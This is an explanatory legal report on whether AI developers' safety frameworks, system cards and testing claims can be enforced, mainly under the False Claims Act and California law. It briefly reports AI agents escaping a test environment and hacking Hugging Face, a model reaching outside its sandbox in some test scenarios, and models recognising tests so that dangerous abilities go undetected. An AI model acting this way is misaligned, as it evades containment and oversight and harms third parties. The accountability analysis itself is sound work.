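# Enforceability of Voluntary Safety Certifications and Testing Claims by AI Developers

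## What do AI developers claim about safety, and what would make a claim enforceable?

Companies that develop advanced AI publish safety statements with almost every model they release. They report the tests they ran, describe the safeguards they added, and promise to do certain things when later models become more capable. Government agencies, businesses and investors read these statements, and some spend or invest money partly because of them. People call the statements voluntary because, for the most part, no law required developers to make them.

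A voluntary statement can have legal consequences. No law requires a shop to advertise its coats as waterproof, but if it does and the coats leak, it has misled its customers, and consumer law allows action against it. Whether an AI developer that misstates its safety testing faces similar consequences depends on its exact wording, who read the statement and which body of law applies.

Developers make most of their safety claims in two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a published policy that sets risk thresholds, the tests for them and the safeguards each threshold triggers. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such risk management remains voluntary, according to the same report, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into legal duties. OpenAI,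 the developer of ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework and grades dangerous capabilities, with Critical as the top level and High just below it. In findings quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI placed its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its thresholds, CB-1, covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The next, CB-2, covers a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

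Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long and covers topics from cyberattacks to the model's own welfare. Google divides the same material for its Gemini 4 Argon model between a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the evaluations behind a High and a Critical finding in biology, a layout useful to a lawyer because it ties particular tests to a particular conclusion. Anthropic states that it ran most of the Fable and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house.

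### Four kinds of statement

The most common safety claim is a report of tests the developer has already run. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic says it evaluated Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological risk before release and concluded that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a more exact result for the next version. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), and the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them.

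The sandbox figure is a testing claim, meaning a statement of fact about which safety tests a developer ran on a model, how it ran them, or what the results were. Someone with the test logs could check it. The CB-2 conclusion is harder to check because it is a judgment based on many results, and Anthropic says it holds that judgment "with some uncertainty". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the newer model does not reach CB-2 either, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher result would have changed the answer.

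Developers also make claims about their current practices, including whether they are complying with their own frameworks. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage of development to the next, and that it monitors its frontier models across "most" deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. A single unmonitored internal deployment with tools on that date would disprove the "all" claim, but disproving the "most" claim would first require agreement on how to count settings. Anthropic goes further towards formal compliance by keeping a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its way of meeting obligations under regimes such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

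Promises about future conduct differ from factual claims because they are neither true nor false when they are made. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic commits to evaluating its models regularly against catastrophic-risk thresholds and publishing the findings. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment if no law required the developer to make it, and governments collected a number of these from developers between 2023 and 2026. If a developer later breaks a promise, courts will usually enforce it only if the other side gave something in return. If the developer never intended to keep it, the promise is much closer to a lie, but proving this requires evidence of what people inside the company intended at the time.

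Small changes in wording can change what a promise covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a change log showing that the company changed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to one about "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the new wording matched its original promise. That may well be right, but anyone who wanted to hold the company to the commitment would first have to establish which text counts and which models are "frontier" models.

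Finally, an outside body may issue a certificate. A certification is a statement to another party that a stated requirement has been met. A developer can certify itself, but a certificate from an independent body ought to carry more weight. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI work. Such a certificate covers the company's procedures, not whether a given model stayed below a given threshold.

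For individual models, developers mostly offer outside testing, which readers can easily mistake for certification. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an unusually consequential example. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, access on 26 October, and SecureBio tested several variants of the model, including one with the separate biological filters switched off. That variant refused only 2.1% of requests on a benchmark about evading DNA suppliers' screening, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

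The outside test changed the product, which many certificates fail to do. But SecureBio's summary reports what SecureBio measured and does not find that the model met a requirement. The standard SecureBio aims to follow, AEF-1, covers how evaluators conduct and disclose independent assessments. Similarly, Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, but a buyer cannot infer from this that any of them approved it. A developer that described such testing as approval would be making its own claim, possibly a false one.

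### What "enforceable" means

A safety claim is enforceable only if someone has the right to take legal action over it, the law recognizes a wrong that fits the statement, and the remedy is worth the cost of getting it. A customer who paid twenty dollars for a month's subscription might have a good case but no reason to spend thousands proving it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a related test from political theory, under which accountability requires that someone can observe the conduct and that a competent body can demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices as strong on accountability because the agency can require label changes and withdraw a product's authorization. Rost classifies AI developers' voluntary commitments as self-governance and rates their institutional design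 the weakest of the six arrangements compared. These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, and they concern institutions in general, so they cannot settle whether a particular lawsuit would succeed. They do help explain why a very detailed system card may change little by itself, since it supplies information but does not give anyone the power to impose consequences.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), one of the two claims rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. That claim includes an allegation that OpenAI made misleading statements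 about the safety of its development and testing. The other claim is public nuisance, which concerns conduct that harms a community and does not depend on what the company said about that conduct.

California therefore has authority to sue and a legal claim that may fit, but the remedy is less certain. The state wants injunctions, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents in testing. If a court counted each occasion as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, and an order to change how the company trains its models could cost far more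 than any penalty.

OpenAI disputes the premise of California's suit. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

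### One false sentence and five questions

The California suit involves both statements and conduct, as most real disputes will, so it is easier to compare the different bodies of law using a hypothetical case. Suppose a developer publishes this sentence with a new model: "Before release we completed our biological-misuse tests and the model stayed below our threshold." In fact, the developer ran only half of the tests.

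The example is invented but realistic in form. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a biology model released in October, lists eight biological and chemical evaluations by name. If the invented developer had a similar list, it would have run four of the eight. Any legal route raises the same five questions.

The claim that the tests were completed was plainly false. The claim about the threshold is less clearly false, since the model may have scored low on every test the developer did run, and whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the test is scored. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on a test of biological-risk knowledge when OpenAI gave no credit for refusals, and 85.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to estimate abilities that safety training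 might hide. The indicative threshold for High capability was 80%. OpenAI kept the model in the High category, but a developer that preferred to give no credit for refusals could have called the same model "below our threshold". Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape detection. A truthful report of testing may therefore be weaker evidence about danger than it seems, but this does not excuse a false report that the tests took place.

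A statement is material if it could affect the decision of the person who received it, though each statute sets its own version of this test. Four missing biology tests would presumably matter a lot to a public health agency buying the model for laboratory work, but a firm that wanted help with invoices might not have read the testing claim.

Liability can depend on what the speaker knew. Scienter is the state of mind that a law requires for liability, and some laws require much more than others. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected a published score for its GPT-6 Astra model from 61.6% to 59.2% because the outside evaluator had run the original test with web search on, while the comparison models had run without it. The first figure was a wrong basis for comparison, but an error that the company finds and corrects does not look like fraud. In the invented case, an executive might have approved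 the sentence knowing that four tests were missing, or might have approved it without asking anyone. The second possibility is probably more common in large organizations, and much of the legal argument is about it. California makes the stronger allegation, that OpenAI knew. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as alleging that OpenAI "knowingly" developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards.

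Whether a safety claim is enforceable depends partly on who relied on it or lost by it. A customer who chose a model because of a false safety claim paid for an assurance and did not get it, even if the model never helps anyone do harm. That loss is hard to price. A member of the public who bought nothing may face some of the same risk but have no transaction to complain about.

An attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but private groups have a harder time because American courts generally require a private plaintiff to show that it was itself injured. Public Citizen and other nonprofit organizations nevertheless sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California filed its case, and asked for a halt to further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

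The possible routes to enforcement differ in who pays and who can sue, regardless of the evidence about the tests. The government-buyer route in the table refers to the False Claims Act, the US statute on false claims for federal money.

| Route | Who pays | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Government buyer | The federal government | The Justice Department, or a private person on the government's behalf |
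| Investor or customer | The investor or customer | The investor or customer; for investors, also the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Consumer agency | Consumers | The Federal Trade Commission |
| State attorney general | Consumers, or nobody | The state's attorney general |
| Special AI statute | Nobody needs to | The official whom the statute names; under California's SB 53, the attorney general |
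| Bare pledge | Nobody | Usually nobody |

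## How does a false certification to a government buyer create liability?

The federal government has a stronger remedy for a false statement than an ordinary customer does. Under the False Claims Act, it can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim, and a private person who knows of the fraud can sue on its behalf. Congress passed the Act in 1863 because suppliers were defrauding the Union Army, according to the Department of Justice's *The False Claims Act* (2011). The Act originally allowed the government to recover double its loss plus $2,000 per claim, and Congress raised the multiple to three in 1986. The Justice Department now uses the Act against software vendors and universities as well as military suppliers.

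The Act covers anyone who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented, a false or fraudulent claim" for payment, as quoted in Counsel Stack's *False claims*. It also covers anyone who knowingly makes a false statement that is material to such a claim. Both provisions require a request for federal money, so a company could publish a false certificate and owe nothing under the Act if nobody relied on it to bill the government. The words "causes to be presented" also cover a company whose customers send the bills.

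### The elements and the remedy

Suppose a vendor sells software to a federal agency, and every invoice states that the software meets a named security standard. If the software does not meet it, the vendor has made a false express certification. Now suppose the contract requires the standard but the invoices never mention it. The vendor has written nothing untrue, but the agency would probably assume it was paying for software that met the contract. Lawyers call this implied certification. It is harder to judge because a court has to decide how much a vendor implies by submitting an ordinary bill.

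A false certification to a government buyer creates liability only if the plaintiff proves four elements: a false statement or fraudulent course of conduct, scienter, materiality, and a resulting government payment. Judge Marc Treadwell of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia considered each of them in *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC*, a June 2025 ruling about medical software.

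If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The official text of the statute on GovInfo sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation. By 2025 the adjusted range was $14,308 to $28,619. Suppose the agency in the example paid $1.2 million over a year for software that was worth only $900,000 without the promised security. The loss is $300,000, which triples to $900,000. Twelve false invoices add between about $172,000 and $343,000 in penalties. If a court decided instead that the agency would have paid nothing for uncertified software, the loss would be the whole $1.2 million, which triples to $3.6 million. How the court measures the loss can therefore affect the total more than the penalties do.

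Penalties matter more when the bills are small and numerous. A hundred thousand false claims would carry at least $1.4 billion in penalties even if each was for a few dollars, although the constitutional ban on excessive fines may limit what a court can impose. A court can also reduce the damages multiple to two for a defendant that reports its own violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates fully.

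### *Escobar* and the limits of implied certification

The leading case on implied certification arose after a young woman died following mental health treatment at a Massachusetts clinic. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, had covered the treatment. The clinic had broken state rules on licensing and supervision, according to the NC Bar Blog's *Triple Canopy and Evolving Standards of Materiality*. The woman's parents sued under the False Claims Act, arguing that by billing Medicaid the clinic had implicitly represented that it was following those rules.

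In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a unanimous Supreme Court held that implied false certification can create liability, at least when two conditions are met. The request for payment must make specific representations about the goods or services, and the defendant's failure to disclose its breach of a material requirement must make those representations misleading. SCOTUSblog's *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* lists this as the first of the Court's two holdings. The clinic's bills met the first condition because they used codes for particular kinds of counselling and staff. Anyone reading the codes would have assumed that the staff had the qualifications the state required for those jobs.

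This rule applies the law of half-truths to invoices. A bill for "counselling by a psychologist" is misleading if the person who provided it was not qualified as a psychologist. An omission is much less likely to make a bill for "services rendered, $200" misleading, because that bill gives almost no detail about the service. The Court did not decide whether a bare request for payment could ever be enough for liability.

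The second holding was that breaking a rule can create liability even if the government never labeled the rule a condition of payment, and that the label alone is not enough to create liability. If it were, an agency could turn any trivial rule into grounds for triple damages by adding a sentence to the contract. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion gave the example of a health contractor that must buy American-made staplers. Under the view he rejected, a contractor that billed for its medical services without disclosing that it used foreign staplers would have committed fraud.

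Materiality depends on whether the breach would have affected the government's decision to pay. The statute defines a material statement as one with a natural tendency to influence payment, or one capable of influencing it. Despite this broad wording, the Court called the standard "demanding", as Manatt's *False Claims Act* reports. If the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing that the claimant broke a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. Conversely, evidence that the government usually refuses to pay when it finds this kind of breach helps the plaintiff, because it suggests that the requirement was material.

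The Court wanted to limit the Act's reach. Akin Gump's *Summary and Significance of the Supreme Court's Decision in Escobar* (2016) quotes the Court's statement that the Act is not "an all-purpose antifraud statute", nor a way to punish ordinary breaches of contract or regulation. Defendants have relied on that statement since. The argument about continued payment is particularly useful to them, because agencies often keep paying for something they need while they resolve a problem with it.

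### What the defendant believed

The Act requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly", which covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance, and reckless disregard. Deliberate ignorance means intentionally avoiding finding out whether a claim is true. Under *Permenter*, a defendant is reckless if it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claims are false and submits them anyway. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud, but an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness is not enough.

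Until 2023, some courts let a defendant escape liability by offering a reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule under which its claim was true, even if nobody at the company had held that reading when it sent the bill. This defence made many of these cases very hard to win. The Supreme Court rejected it in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). The relators alleged that pharmacies had reported inflated "usual and customary" prices, a phrase whose meaning was open to dispute, to government health programs by leaving out discounts given to many customers. The Court held that scienter refers to what the defendants themselves knew and believed, "not to what an objectively reasonable person may have known or believed" (quoted in *Permenter*).

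Under *SuperValu*, a company that sincerely adopted a mistaken reading of a requirement has a good answer to the charge of scienter, though it may still have to explain why it never checked. A clever reading that its lawyers offer later is a poor answer if staff wrote at the time that they were probably breaking the requirement. Internal emails, meeting notes and bug reports therefore become the most important evidence in the case.

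### A software certificate and other people's claims

Both rounds of litigation over eClinicalWorks, which makes electronic health record software, show how these rules apply to a technical certificate. A federal program let developers have such software certified against published criteria. The law did not require certification, but doctors needed certified software to earn certain federal incentive payments, so uncertified products were difficult to sell.

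eClinicalWorks settled the first case in 2017 for about $155 million, so no court decided whether the government's allegations were true. The Justice Department alleged that the company had tailored its software to the certification test, which used 16 drug codes. The company had allegedly written those 16 codes into the program instead of giving it the ability to retrieve any code from the full database. The software could then pass the test without the capability that the test was meant to measure. Doctors who relied on the certificate claimed incentive payments, and the government alleged that eClinicalWorks had caused them to submit false claims.

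The second case, *Permenter*, began in October 2018 and concerned a later version of the software. The relators were three computer specialists whose firm supported about 200 medical practices, most of which used eClinicalWorks. They alleged that the software let people read and change patient records without a username or password, and that it left some patient documents unencrypted on local computers. They argued that the company had therefore lied when it attested that the software met the certification criteria.

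On falsity, eClinicalWorks said that the relators had at most a reasonable difference of opinion with it. This can be a serious defence. In 2019, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia held that a doctor's sincere clinical judgment about whether a patient is dying is not false merely because another doctor disagrees. Judge Treadwell found that the software criteria were different. They specified things like unique user identities, tamper-resistant logs and minimum strengths for cryptographic functions, and a qualified person could check whether the software had them.

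He also rejected the idea that passing a test would settle the question. The company pointed out that it had passed certification tests in April 2021, but the certificate at issue dated from December 2017. More importantly, the company had promised that its software met the criteria "whether or not it is tested". Some criteria had no formal test, so the certifying body had to accept the developer's own attestation. When a certifier checks less, the certificate depends more on the developer's word, which makes it easier to argue that a false attestation caused the certification.

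The evidence on scienter came largely from the 2017 settlement, which required eClinicalWorks to pay for an independent software overseer. On 14 November 2017 the company certified in writing that it had successfully completed the required testing for several of the security criteria. Four weeks later the overseer reported that it could not tell whether the software met all the certification requirements, because the company had done only the minimum quality checking needed to pass the tests. The company argued that its efforts to comply with the law showed good faith. Judge Treadwell thought a jury could disagree, given that the company had no written certification policies before the settlement.

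The company's best argument on materiality came from *Escobar*. The government had learned of the allegations, but it did not withdraw the certificate and went on paying. The district court gave several reasons why this was not decisive. Knowing that someone has alleged a breach is different from knowing that the breach occurred. There was also evidence that eClinicalWorks had given the overseer inaccurate information, which the overseer then passed to the government. In one instance, the company's reports indicated that a problem persisted for 1.6% of identified customers, but the overseer later found that the figure was about 93%. The payments went to doctors who had done nothing wrong, and the Justice Department said that Medicare was arguably obliged to make them while the certificate stood. The government also took action, sending the company a list of vulnerabilities and demanding immediate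 fixes, some of which arrived within 12 hours.

eClinicalWorks also argued that no breach of patient records had resulted. Judge Treadwell answered that the government had paid for certified software, so a jury could find that certification was central to the bargain. The damages calculation followed the same reasoning. The relators' expert recalculated each doctor's bonus as if the doctor had used no certified product, and one estimate put the overpayment at up to $388 million before tripling. The company objected that a full refund would be wrong because its software had some value, but the relators were not seeking the price of the software.

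The relators' second theory failed completely. They alleged that the software also violated the security rules under HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of medical records, and that this made every bill from every doctor who used it false. But eClinicalWorks had not obtained its certificate by attesting that the software complied with all of those rules. Compliance depended on how each medical practice operated, and the relators could not name one practice that was out of compliance when it submitted a bill. Medicare was also paying those bills for the treatment that doctors had provided.

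Both theories relied on many of the same alleged flaws in the same product, but only one could go to a jury. That theory tied a specific attestation to a specific payment, while for the other the relators could point only to a general duty. I think this distinction is the most useful part of the ruling. The court decided only whether the case could go to trial, so the ruling establishes what a jury could find, not that eClinicalWorks committed fraud.

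### Cybersecurity claims without a breach

In October 2021 the Justice Department announced the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, under which it uses the False Claims Act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. The resulting settlements closely resemble the eClinicalWorks case but involve smaller sums.

One of these cases concerned a self-reported cybersecurity score. Defense contractors that handle sensitive information must assess their own systems against a list of security controls and report a score, with a maximum of 110. In December 2020, Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for its campus. The government alleged that the university had no campus-wide system, and that the assessment covered a "fictitious" environment that would never handle the information in question. It also alleged that a laboratory doing defense research had gone without antivirus software. The Georgia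 Tech Research Corporation, which contracts on the university's behalf, agreed in September 2025 to pay $875,000. Of that, $201,250 went to the two relators, who had worked on the university's cybersecurity team.

The allegation did not depend on whether the right score was 98 or 80, because no score could have been accurate if the assessment described a system that did not exist. A dispute over the score alone could have looked like a matter of judgment, since assessors can disagree about whether a control is in place.

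In the other settlement, two months earlier, Illumina, which sells DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over systems it had sold to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. The government alleged that Illumina lacked an adequate program for building security into its products and had falsely represented that its software met recognized cybersecurity standards. The government did not allege that anyone had broken into a machine or that a patient had been harmed, and it took the position that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred.

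This fits how the Act measures loss, which is complete once the government has paid for a missing safeguard. Still, both cases settled without any finding of liability, and a company may settle a weak case to avoid the cost of fighting it. The settlements are therefore good evidence of what the Justice Department will pursue but only modest evidence of what a court would hold. *Permenter* is better evidence of how a court would rule because a judge there considered the argument that there was no breach and declined to end the case on that ground.

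### Private suits and who controls them

Relators start most of these cases. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, they filed 1,297 suits, and the government reported recovering more than $6.8 billion under the Act. Both figures were records, and most of the money came from health care cases.

A relator files the complaint under seal, hidden from the defendant, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate. The government can then take over the case or leave the relator to pursue it alone. The relator normally receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government takes over and 25% to 30% if it declines, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025). On a $10 million recovery, a relator who went on alone would receive between $2.5 million and $3 million, which is enough to persuade some people to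 risk their careers. A relator does not have to be an employee, as *Permenter* shows, but someone who merely repeats allegations that are already public generally cannot sue unless they were an original source of the information.

The case still belongs to the government, which can end it even after declining to join. Willett (2026) upheld such a dismissal on 13 November in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*. Brook Jackson had worked for about two weeks at a company that ran three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration, and the company fired her the same day. Her suit alleged that Pfizer's submissions contained fabricated or manipulated data, that the agency would not have authorized the vaccine if it had known, and that the government bought doses because of the authorization.

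The government first declined to join Jackson's case, and later intervened to have it dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for documents. The Fifth Circuit appeals court held that the trial judge had acted within his discretion in granting the dismissal. Under a 2023 Supreme Court decision, courts defer heavily to the government on such requests. Jackson therefore never had the chance to prove at trial that the data were false, and the ruling did not settle whether they were. An agency that has publicly backed a product may not want a relator to attack the tests behind it, and the Act lets the government seek to have her case dismissed.

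Defendants have also argued that relator suits are unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed and dismissed a Medicare fraud case brought by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor. The judge reasoned that a relator exercises so much government power that she must be an officer of the United States, and that the Constitution requires officers to be properly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed the dismissal on 1 September 2026. Branch (2026), in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, explained that an officer holds a continuing position, whereas a relator's role lasts for one case, passes to no successor and carries no regular pay.

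The Eleventh Circuit's ruling leaves relator suits intact for now. Chenery (2026), in *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered*, notes that the ruling agrees with every other federal appeals court to have considered the question. But the Eleventh Circuit decided only the argument about appointments. It sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether relator suits take away executive power that belongs to the President, or leave the President too little control over how the law is enforced.

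Mondaq's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* reports that a similar challenge was still pending in the Third Circuit after the September decision. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* reports that the Third Circuit heard argument in March over a $1.64 billion award in a relator's case. Three Supreme Court justices have signalled interest in the issue. If the Supreme Court struck down relator suits, the Justice Department could still bring False Claims Act cases itself, but it would have to find many more of them without a relator and pursue on its own the kind of case it declined to join in *Permenter*.

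## Could false-certification liability reach an AI developer's testing claims?

The certificate in *Permenter* mattered because federal incentive payments depended on it. A system card, however, is published for everyone, and federal money depends on its accuracy only if a contract or bid makes the card part of a sale. Agencies have begun to ask for these cards, but most of their new contract terms concern political bias and the handling of government data, with very little about tests for dangerous capabilities.

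### What federal buyers ask about testing

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued general guidance on buying AI in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*, the memo recommends that agencies comparing bids consider how vendors protect personal information. That gives vendors a reason to make claims about privacy in their bids, but not about biological misuse.

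OMB's director, Russell Vought, followed this in December 2025 with M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies to require that any large language model they buy be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must also ask vendors for model, system or data cards, which makes the system card part of the paperwork of a federal sale. They should identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". Vendors must supply a card, but the memo does not list tests for dangerous capabilities that the card must report. Agencies can request extra detail about red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but that detail also concerns biased output.

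A footnote in the memo may matter more because it lets an agency use the same documents more broadly when comparing bids, if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency could therefore score bidders on their misuse testing, and a false card could help decide who wins.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an instruction to its contracting officers, contains the clause that comes closest to covering a false testing claim. If the government asks, the contractor must describe the "pre-deployment red-teaming and adversarial testing performed". A false answer would breach the contractor's transparency obligations, which the parties agree are material and are conditions of payment. But the clause doesn't list any dangerous-capability tests that a developer must run, so a developer that truthfully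 reported running no biology tests could comply with this part of the clause. The clause also doesn't cover the contracts under which outside organizations run the department's laboratories.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use. An early draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to supply system cards and their bias-testing methods on request. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the final version took effect on 19 October. It calls for "reasonable efforts" on accuracy, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and requires notice within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government can also run its own automated assessments, including for safety.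 Neither FedScoop nor Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) mentions a duty to run misuse tests before release.

Defence contracts are harder to assess. Outsiders can rarely read them, so the public cannot check whether any frontier developer's contract makes a safety test a condition of payment. The OMB and Energy documents both exempt national security systems, although they encourage agencies to apply the same terms where practicable. The best-known dispute was about how the military could use a model, not how the developer had tested it. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the government's public break with Anthropic after a disagreement with the Pentagon over use for "all lawful purposes".

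### What a plaintiff would have to prove

Suppose the hypothetical developer sells its model to the Energy Department under that clause. When the department asks what adversarial testing it performed, the developer repeats its false claim that it completed the biological-misuse tests, although it ran only four of the eight. It then bills the department monthly.

The department's question links the sentence to the contract. If the sentence had appeared only in a public system card that the contract never mentioned, a relator would face much the same problem as the *Permenter* relators did with their failed theory about medical privacy rules. The relator could show a general expectation but no specific promise tied to the payment.

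The monthly bills are the claims for payment. If they read "model access, one month", they make no specific representation about testing, so implied certification under *Escobar* would be hard to argue. The written answer is much better evidence because it is an express false statement to the buyer.

The case could easily fail for lack of evidence that the agency cared. Mondaq's *ND Ill. Dismisses FCA Cybersecurity Claim Premised On Regulatory Noncompliance* (2026) describes a suit by a former employee of Archer Daniels Midland, a food-processing company that received more than $1 billion in federal contracts and grants. He alleged that the company had misrepresented its cybersecurity while keeping sensitive information in an unencrypted repository. He pointed to more than 250 contracts, but the court found he had not plausibly alleged that the government considered the company's cybersecurity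 in any specific payment decision. It dismissed the complaint but left him free to try again. As in *Escobar*, making compliance a condition of payment was not enough to show that the government cared about it.

The label in the Energy clause would therefore help a plaintiff, but it would not settle the matter. The invented case is stronger than the Archer Daniels Midland suit in one respect, because biological-misuse tests are much closer to what an agency gets when it buys a model for laboratory work. Archer Daniels Midland's contracts and grants concerned food commodities and biofuel, and an agency can buy grain without considering the seller's encryption. A plaintiff would still want emails in which officials discussed the tests, or an earlier purchase that the department delayed because tests were missing.

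The developer would have a good reply in the same clause. If a contractor breaches it, the department can send a notice, set a period for fixing the problem, and withhold payment if the contractor fails to fix it. The developer could argue that the department would normally respond to four missing tests by asking for them and continuing to pay in the meantime. GSA's right to run its own safety assessments can also be argued both ways, since it shows that the government cares about safety but suggests that it doesn't rely on the vendor's word.

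Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, raise the broader difficulty that agencies buy AI knowing it is unreliable, so a court may conclude that they accepted its flaws. This reasoning seems right for a claim such as "95% accurate" but weaker for a claim about testing, because an agency that accepts an imperfect model has not agreed to receive false reports about how the developer tested it.

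The same distinction affects knowledge. Fina and Suzor expect contractors to argue that they could not have known what a "black box" model would do. But a company can count the tests it ran without understanding how the model works. Under *SuperValu*, knowledge would depend on what the people who approved the statement believed and whether they avoided asking. GSA's clause is narrower. According to Legal 500, a contractor's 72-hour deadline for reporting a material violation runs from "actual knowledge", so an executive who never asks may never trigger it. Not asking is much riskier under the False Claims Act, which also covers deliberate ignorance.

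### A lie that wins the contract

When invoices are uninformative, a plaintiff can instead challenge how the developer won the contract. Under the theory of fraudulent inducement, a lie that persuades an agency to sign a contract makes the later bills false, even if each bill accurately describes what the vendor delivered. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1943 in *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess*, where electrical contractors had rigged their bids for federally funded projects.

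This makes the bid more important than the invoice. The plaintiff has to show that the false statement reached the people choosing a vendor and could have influenced them. A scoring sheet that gave points for misuse testing would be excellent evidence. The Justice Department is already looking at documents from the bidding stage. National Law Review's *The Expanding False Claims Act* notes that representations in proposals and questionnaires may now create liability even without conventional billing misconduct.

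Timing limits the theory more for AI than for most products, because an agency often buys access to a service and the developer replaces the model behind it during the contract. A system card published six months after the agency signed cannot have induced the original purchase, but it could still influence the agency's decision to renew or to accept the new model.

### When a reseller sends the invoice

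Agencies often get models through cloud companies and other resellers, so the developer may never bill the government. The Act's words "causes to be presented" cover this situation in principle. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) warns that a developer can be liable even without its own government contract if it sells to contractors and knows government requirements apply to its product, and the product's use results in false claims.

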